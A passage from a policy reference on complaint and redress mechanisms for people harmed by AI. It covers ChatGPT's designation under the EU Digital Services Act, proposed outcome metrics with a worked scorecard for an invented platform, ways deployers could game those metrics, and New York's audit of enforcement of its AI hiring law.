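On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU over the six months to September 2026, far above the threshold of 45 million.

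OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to fundamental rights, minors and elections, among other things. The assessment is annual, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA also brings independent audits, access to data for researchers and more frequent transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Under the standard calendar, reports covering January to June are due by the end of August, and those covering July to December are due by the end of February.

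Audits could reveal problems that the templates miss. The accounting firm KPMG compared the 2024/25 audit reports on designated services. Auditors most often found that companies had not met the requirement to tell people promptly what the company had decided about their notice and how they could challenge it. They gave a negative opinion on this point in 43% of the reports. Access to internal data may be even more useful for measuring redress. Approved researchers can request it to study serious risks and whether the company's measures against them work, and they could argue that a sample of rejected notices falls within that purpose.

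It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web. But ChatGPT often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is undecided whether the Commission will designate the chat function in its own right, though OpenAI may have to assess it as a system related to search. This matters for people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer before it routinely searched the web for people's names.

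### Whether the complaint rules apply to a chatbot

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. That designation doesn't give people harmed by ChatGPT's answers a right to an internal appeal or an outside review. Those rights are in Articles 20 and 21 of the Act, which apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and make it available to the public.

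Parts of ChatGPT may still count as a platform. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid, partly because users can build and share GPTs. OpenAI already says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. If GPTs fall under that article, someone who reported a defamatory GPT could contest OpenAI's refusal to remove it, but someone defamed in an ordinary answer probably could not complain under Article 20.

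Even the basic duty to accept notices of illegal content, in Article 16, applies only to hosting services, which store information that users provide. Scholars disagree about whether search engines count as hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse say they do, because search engines store users' queries to work properly. But the model generates the text of a false answer about a third person, so this argument may not help that person. The Munich court held Google liable because its AI Overviews were Google's own statements. The same reasoning could make a chatbot company liable in court for a false statement while leaving that statement outside the Act's complaint system, which deals with content from users.

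OpenAI offers an Article 16 form for reporting illegal content, so harmed people have a channel whichever legal reading is correct. But if ChatGPT search is treated like Google Search, OpenAI could fill in every required field from 2027 without publishing how many internal complaints succeeded.

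## Outcome metrics for AI deployers

To show whether its redress works, a deployer would have to publish far more than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google do now. The metrics below are this reference's proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

The published list of metrics closest to the set proposed here is in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a conceptual paper. It warns against judging an objection process only by the number of cases, because people may not know the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. It recommends also looking at the filing rate, accessibility tests, average processing time, accepted corrections, claimants' satisfaction and recurrence. The set proposed here leaves out average processing time, because a deployer can lower it by refusing people quickly, and also covers people who never complained.

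### The metrics

| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed-person remedy rate | People with a lasting remedy | All people harmed, including those who never complained | Case files, random samples of outputs, surveys | A narrow definition of harm shrinks the denominator |
| Wrongful rejection rate | Valid complaints refused or closed without a remedy | All valid complaints | Blind re-review of a random sample | Reviewers apply the deployer's policy instead of the law and the full facts |
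| Wrongful grant rate | Invalid complaints upheld | All invalid complaints | Blind re-review of a random sample | The deployer kept no copy of what it deleted |
| On-time remedy rate, with the 90th percentile time to remedy | Valid complaints remedied within the limit | Valid complaints whose deadline has passed | Case log, linked by person | Overdue cases are missing, or each message counts as a new case |
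| Delivery rate | People who received the whole remedy promised to them | People for whom it has fallen due | Payment and deletion records, calls to a sample of claimants | The paperwork shows payments that never arrived |
| Share still holding after 90 days | Remedies still in place | Remedies delivered at least 90 days ago | Recurrence tests, searches for copies | The tests use easy prompts |
| External reversal rate | Reversals by an outside body that saw the material | All decisions by that body after seeing the material | The body's rulings | Default decisions are mixed in |
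| Share of rulings carried out | Rulings for the claimant that the deployer carried out | All rulings for the claimant, including default decisions | Deployer's records, checked with claimants | Rulings that agreed with the deployer count as carried out |
| Contacts per remedy | Forms, messages and calls from people with valid complaints | People with a lasting remedy | Contact log | People who gave up are missing |
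| Gaps between groups and languages | Any metric above, for one group | The same metric for another group | Case files, voluntary surveys | The groups are too small to compare |
| System-change share | Upheld complaints that led to a recorded change | All upheld complaints | Change log with case numbers | Apologies and unrelated updates count as changes |

Deployers should report the number of default decisions on its own line next to the external reversal rate. When the remedy is money, they should report the compensation ratio next to the delivery rate.

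The gap between groups is the difference between their results. For wrongful rejections, it corresponds to equality of opportunity, an established idea in research on algorithmic fairness. *Just AI Governance* describes this as a test of whether qualified people in each group are similarly likely to get a positive decision, and here the qualified people are those with valid complaints.

Counting complaints by country won't reveal a language barrier. Appeals Centre Europe reviews content in most EU languages, but people must fill in its forms in one of seven. It has no forms in Lithuanian, Greek or Slovak, yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia were among the five countries that sent it the most eligible disputes per head. Bulk filing by organisations may explain this. Test calls and messages are a more direct check. CNHI reports that New York State auditors made 25 test calls to a domestic violence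 hotline, sent it 20 texts and 20 web messages, and found missing responses and poor translations.

The metrics include the system-change share because few of the people harmed complain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that algorithmic harm is usually small for each person but large in total, and that individual grievance procedures handle this kind of harm worst. Fixing the system can protect people who will never file a complaint. A deployer can use the outcome categories of Pi and colleagues to decide what counts as a change. Repairing or withdrawing the system, reforming a policy and changing how a service operates would count, but public statements and surface-level adjustments, which they class as symbolic, would not.

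### A completed scorecard

Suppose the invented platform from the earlier sections publicly sums up its year as "1,500 complaints, all closed, median one day." Its scorecard follows. The figures for timing, outside rulings, contacts, languages and system changes are newly invented, and the rest repeat the earlier examples. The platform set its own limit of 14 days.

| Metric | Result | Calculation |
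|---|---|---|
| Harmed-person remedy rate | 4.3% (range 2.2% to 8.6%) | 432 ÷ 10,000 |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 40% (range 36% to 43%) | 400 ÷ 1,000 |
| Wrongful grant rate | 8% | 40 ÷ 500 |
| On-time remedy rate | 31% | 310 ÷ 1,000 |
| 90th percentile time to remedy | Not reached | Only 480 of 1,000 people got a remedy |
| Delivery rate | 80% | 480 ÷ 600 |
| Share still holding after 90 days | 90% | 432 ÷ 480 |
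| External reversal rate | 60% | 12 ÷ 20 |
| Default decisions | 30 | |
| Share of rulings carried out | 21% | 9 ÷ 42 |
| Contacts per remedy | 8.1 | 3,500 ÷ 432 |
| Wrongful rejection rate, main language | 35% | 280 ÷ 800 |
| Wrongful rejection rate, other languages | 60% | 120 ÷ 200 |
| System-change share | 5% | 32 ÷ 640 |

The public statement is true. The platform closed all 1,500 complaints, and the median time to closure was one day. But 860 of those closures were rejections, so the median would be one day even if every upheld complaint had taken three months. There is no median time to remedy, because fewer than half of the people with valid complaints received a remedy.

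In the scorecard, wrongful rejections left 400 people without a remedy, failed deliveries 120 and recurrences 48, so the platform should start with its rejections, especially those in other languages. Better complaint handling would not help the 9,000 people who never filed a valid complaint. Changes to the system could help them, but only 5% of the platform's upheld complaints have led to such a change.

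### Gaming and how to expose it

A deployer can improve any one of these metrics without helping anybody. The remedy is to publish each metric with another that gets worse, or stays bad, when the first improves without helping anybody.

| Metric | Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed-person remedy rate | Narrow the definition of harm | Wrongful rejection rate, with independent reviewers deciding which complaints are valid |
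| Wrongful rejection rate | Discourage filing, so that only people with overwhelming evidence complain | Harmed-person remedy rate |
| Wrongful grant rate | Reject nearly everything | Wrongful rejection rate |
| On-time remedy rate | Restart the clock with each message | Contacts per remedy |
| Delivery rate | Promise less | Compensation ratio |
| Share still holding after 90 days | Test with easy prompts | Contacts per remedy, because people have to complain again |
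| External reversal rate | Withhold the material in cases the deployer would lose | Number of default decisions |
| Share of rulings carried out | Restore an account, then suspend it again | Share still holding after 90 days |
| Contacts per remedy | Make it hard to write back | Harmed-person remedy rate |
| Gaps between groups | Treat the better-served group worse | The rate for each group, published separately |
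| System-change share | Record trivial changes | The number of people harmed in the next sample of outputs |

Closing cases as "resolved" is the simplest way to make redress look effective, and the platform's public statement relies on it. This doesn't change the wrongful rejection rate, which doesn't depend on closure codes.

It is harder to spot a platform narrowing which complaints count as valid. Suppose the platform rewrites its policy to allow any sexual image labelled as parody. Reviewers who apply the new policy find that only 43 of the 200 sampled rejected complaints were valid, instead of 93. That implies about 185 wrongful rejections and a rate of 24%, down from 40%, although the platform treats people no better. Appeals Centre Europe would probably miss this because it checks platforms against their own rules. Reviewers who also apply the law would still find a rate of 40%.

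Discouraging filing can make several figures look better. Suppose the platform starts to demand a notarised copy of the claimant's passport, and only 300 people with valid complaints still file. Their cases are well documented, and the platform upholds 240. The wrongful rejection rate falls from 40% to 20%. If the platform still delivers 80% of its remedies and 90% of those last, about 173 people end up with a lasting remedy, and the harmed-person remedy rate drops from 4.3% to 1.7%.

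The platform can restart the clock by opening a new case whenever a claimant writes again. If it also counted only cases that ended in a remedy, it might report that 450 of 480, or 94%, were remedied on time. The on-time remedy rate is 31% when measured from each person's first complaint. An outsider who saw the 94% next to 8.1 contacts per remedy would have good reason to request the log, since people who get a prompt remedy seldom have to write many times.

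These pairs of figures won't reveal manipulation if the deployer manipulates both. The harmed-person remedy rate exposes several of the tricks, but it depends on an estimate of how many people were harmed, which the deployer may have made itself, so someone outside the deployer also has to check the figures.

### Who checks the figures

Independent review is the best way to check which complaints were valid. Someone outside the deployer should pick the case numbers at random. If the deployer can't produce a file, the reviewers should count it as a wrongful rejection unless the claimant's own records show otherwise. Without this rule, a deployer could lower its measured rate of wrongful rejections by losing files.

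Controlled reports can detect complaints that a form blocked, since these leave no file to re-review. They can also show whether anyone answers a message in Lithuanian. They work less well for decisions about benefits or loans, where a researcher would have to invent a person with a history.

An inspector with access to raw logs can recalculate the on-time remedy rate in an afternoon and compare it with the published one. The logs need to include the time of every contact, decision and remedy, and a code that links the contacts of one person. The inspector can also compare the deployer's figures with outside dispute bodies' records. Eder and colleagues note that regulators may look into discrepancies between a platform's report and a dispute body's report on the same cases.

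Auditors can then check whether the deployer calculated each metric as it says it did. The Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits, and a company must act on the recommendations if the result is not positive, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025). But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, internal AI auditors have full access but no independence, while external auditors often lack access and have no standard method or qualification. A fixed list of numerators and denominators would give external auditors part of a standard method.

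The sample also has to be large enough. *Assessment Template* (Drimmer, 2025), which was not written for AI, explains how an independent monitor can evaluate a company's complaint mechanism against the UN principles. For one of its tests, the monitor reads five or more case files, and for several others it interviews at least three claimants. Among the invented platform's 1,500 files, 400 are wrongful rejections. An auditor who read five files at random would have a 21% chance of finding none of them (1,100 ÷ 1,500, raised to the fifth power). Five files are enough to understand how staff reach decisions, but too few to estimate the rate of wrongful rejections.

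For some tests in Drimmer's template, the monitor also interviews people who never complained and members of vulnerable groups, a strength that most audits lack. Three such interviews can't show how many people don't complain, but they may reveal a reason for not complaining that nobody at the company had thought of.

### New York's audit of a regulator

Harmed people also complain to regulators, whose complaint channels can fail in the same ways. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or assess staff for promotion. These employers must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and relies mainly on complaints.

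In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

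A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the percentage comes from 12 test calls, of which three arrived. With so few calls, the true share of lost complaints could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, and even 43% would be bad.

According to the same post, DCWP received two real complaints in those two years. Lost calls explain little of the low number. If one call in four gets through, two complaints suggest roughly eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. Most affected applicants probably never tried to complain, perhaps because they didn't know that software had screened them. In the formula for the harmed-person remedy rate, the larger loss came before filing.

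DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The small number of complaints can't support that view, because the complaint channel loses most of them. DCWP had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, though some may not turn out to be violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

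The audit mainly covered access and process. Its finding closest to outcomes was that DCWP had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems. With only two complaints, there were hardly any cases to trace through to a remedy.

According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training and tracking of complaints from intake to enforcement. It had enforced the law mainly in response to complaints, citing limited resources, and it declined to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to research why it receives so few complaints, although the lack of complaints is the larger source of missed cases.

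WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who is paying early attention to algorithmic decisions. The department has also proposed a rule on AI chatbots. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page lists breaches of the hiring law that people can report. The Comptroller could repeat the test calls, ideally making more of them and in several languages, to find out whether a call to 311 now reaches the right office.

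### Objections to the metrics

Measurement costs money that could pay for more complaint staff. For the invented platform, a year's checks would take about 350 hours, or a fifth of one full-time job. Two reviewers would need 240 hours in total to judge 360 sampled complaints, staff would need about 85 to check 500 outputs or decisions, and calls to 100 people the platform had promised a remedy would take 25. The cost would barely rise if the platform had a hundred times as many complaints, because the samples could stay the same size. A population survey would cost extra, though several companies could share one.

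Claimants' privacy is a more serious concern, particularly in cases of intimate image abuse. According to the UN commentary reprinted in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31*, complaint mechanisms should publish enough about their performance to build trust while keeping people's identities confidential where necessary. A deployer can publish rates without names and replace very small counts with "fewer than ten". Reviewers need to see files, but the deployer can remove names that don't affect the decision, blur images where the reviewer can judge the case without the detail, and delete its saved copies on a fixed date after the review. Suspected child abuse images must stay with bodies legally allowed to handle them.

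Measuring gaps in redress outcomes between ethnic groups requires sensitive data that the deployer may not hold. *Just AI Governance* notes that collecting such data creates privacy problems, while deleting it doesn't guarantee that the system stops discriminating. A deployer can start by comparing outcomes by language and account status, which it usually knows. For characteristics such as ethnicity, an independent researcher can survey claimants who volunteer and give the deployer only the totals.

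Companies also object that many complaints are false. Some of them are right, but false complaints don't change the wrongful rejection rate. The penalties for false complaints do need checking. Maynard reports in *DSA appeals do they work* that YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints, other platforms reported fewer than 140,000, and all platforms together reported only 438 for unfounded notices. So the penalties fell almost entirely on people contesting a platform's decision. The re-review sample should include whatever people send while they are suspended.

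Rates based on small samples vary widely by chance, so *Just AI Governance* recommends that evaluators publish the numerator, denominator, confidence interval, period and sampling method. If reviewers on the invented platform draw 100 rejections from each language group, the wrongful rejection rate is about 30% to 40% in the main language and 55% to 64% in the others, so the gap is very unlikely to be chance. With ten from each, the ranges would be roughly 15% to 48% and 36% to 71%, and reviewers could not be sure the gap was real.

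Comparisons between companies are risky even with large samples. Maynard warns that platforms' counts are not comparable when the platforms define "complaint" differently, and the same applies to "harm" and "valid". Regulators who want to compare companies could give each company's reviewers the same 50 test cases. If one team finds 30 of them valid and another finds 15, part of the difference between the companies' published rates comes from the reviewers.

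Outcome metrics don't record whether claimants got a hearing, respect and reasons they could follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on research showing that people are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when they get these things. A claimant with an invalid complaint can expect nothing else, so deployers should keep measuring this treatment too, with surveys and checks of their decision letters. But Abiri also warns of organisations that win approval by displaying review boards and policies that change little in practice, and wants remedies to fix both the outcome and the rules. Tracking the share of rulings carried out and the share of complaints that led to a system change would help to expose such displays.

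### A minimum version for small deployers

A directory with three employees can't run blind re-reviews or population surveys. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*, a self-assessment updated in February 2026, covers steps that organisations can already take with little effort. It asks, for example, whether outsiders can report problems, whether someone is responsible for handling them, and whether the organisation records every concern and the result of any investigation.

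The tool suggests 72 hours as a rule of thumb for a timely response, borrowing the figure from the deadline for reporting data breaches. All its questions about reports concern access or process, and an organisation could answer yes to every one without ever having provided a remedy. But the records it asks for are most of what a small deployer needs to measure outcomes:

- Keep one row per harmed person, with the date of the first contact, the decision, the date the remedy took effect and any change to the system. Include people whose harm the deployer found by itself.
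- Check every remedy after 90 days, and again after each model update.
- Once a year, ask an outsider, such as a trade association or another small firm, to decide every rejected complaint again.
- Once a year, check 50 random outputs for the errors that people complained about.
- Publish the counts instead of percentages.

When there are only a dozen rejections, deciding them all again takes little time and removes the sampling error. Checking fifty outputs can reveal a common fault, but it is a weak test. Even if the check finds no errors, up to 6% of all outputs could be wrong by the rule of three. Using the figures from its first example, the directory could publish one line: 400 people harmed, 100 valid complaints, 60 upheld, 40 corrections that lasted.

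### Why no single pass mark suits all harms

A regulator might want to require, say, a wrongful rejection rate below 10% from every deployer. The trouble is that a deployer can usually lower this rate by upholding more doubtful complaints, which raises the wrongful grant rate. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the harm. Suppose the invented platform could choose between two ways of handling its 1,500 complaints:

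| | Strict handling | Generous handling |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints wrongly rejected | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Invalid complaints wrongly upheld | 40 of 500 | 200 of 500 |

Generous handling spares 300 people a wrongful rejection and produces 160 more wrongful grants. It does less harm overall unless a wrongful grant is at least 1.9 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection (300 ÷ 160). For sexual deepfakes, generous handling is the better choice in most cases, because a wrongful grant takes down a lawful picture while a wrongful rejection leaves a victim exposed. For the directory, strict handling could be better, because a wrongful grant could delete a true statement that a physiotherapist has lost her licence, and patients might get hurt.

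The highest remedy rate a deployer can reach also depends on how many of the people harmed it can identify. An agency that stops a benefit knows everyone affected and could in principle repay them all, so a harmed-person remedy rate of 60% would be poor. The same rate would be remarkable for the maker of an image generator, which may have no way to identify the people in the pictures.

A single overall score would be even worse. Only 4.3% of the people harmed by the invented platform have a lasting remedy, but the platform would score about 60% on an average of its harmed-person remedy rate, on-time remedy rate, delivery rate, share of remedies still holding, and shares of valid and invalid complaints decided correctly. *Just AI Governance* argues on similar grounds against combining conflicting demands into one weighted sum, and proposes minimum standards for rights that good average results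 can't offset.

Regulators could apply that idea by setting a minimum for each kind of harm where the stakes are high and the facts are easy to establish. For intimate images, they could set a minimum share to be removed within the legal 48 hours. For stopped benefits, they could set a minimum share of wrongly refused people who have received their arrears. Drimmer's template gives no pass or fail grades, because missing evidence may only mean that nobody collected certain documents. That is reasonable for a first evaluation meant to improve a mechanism, but a deployer that has known for a year which documents it needs has less excuse for not having them.
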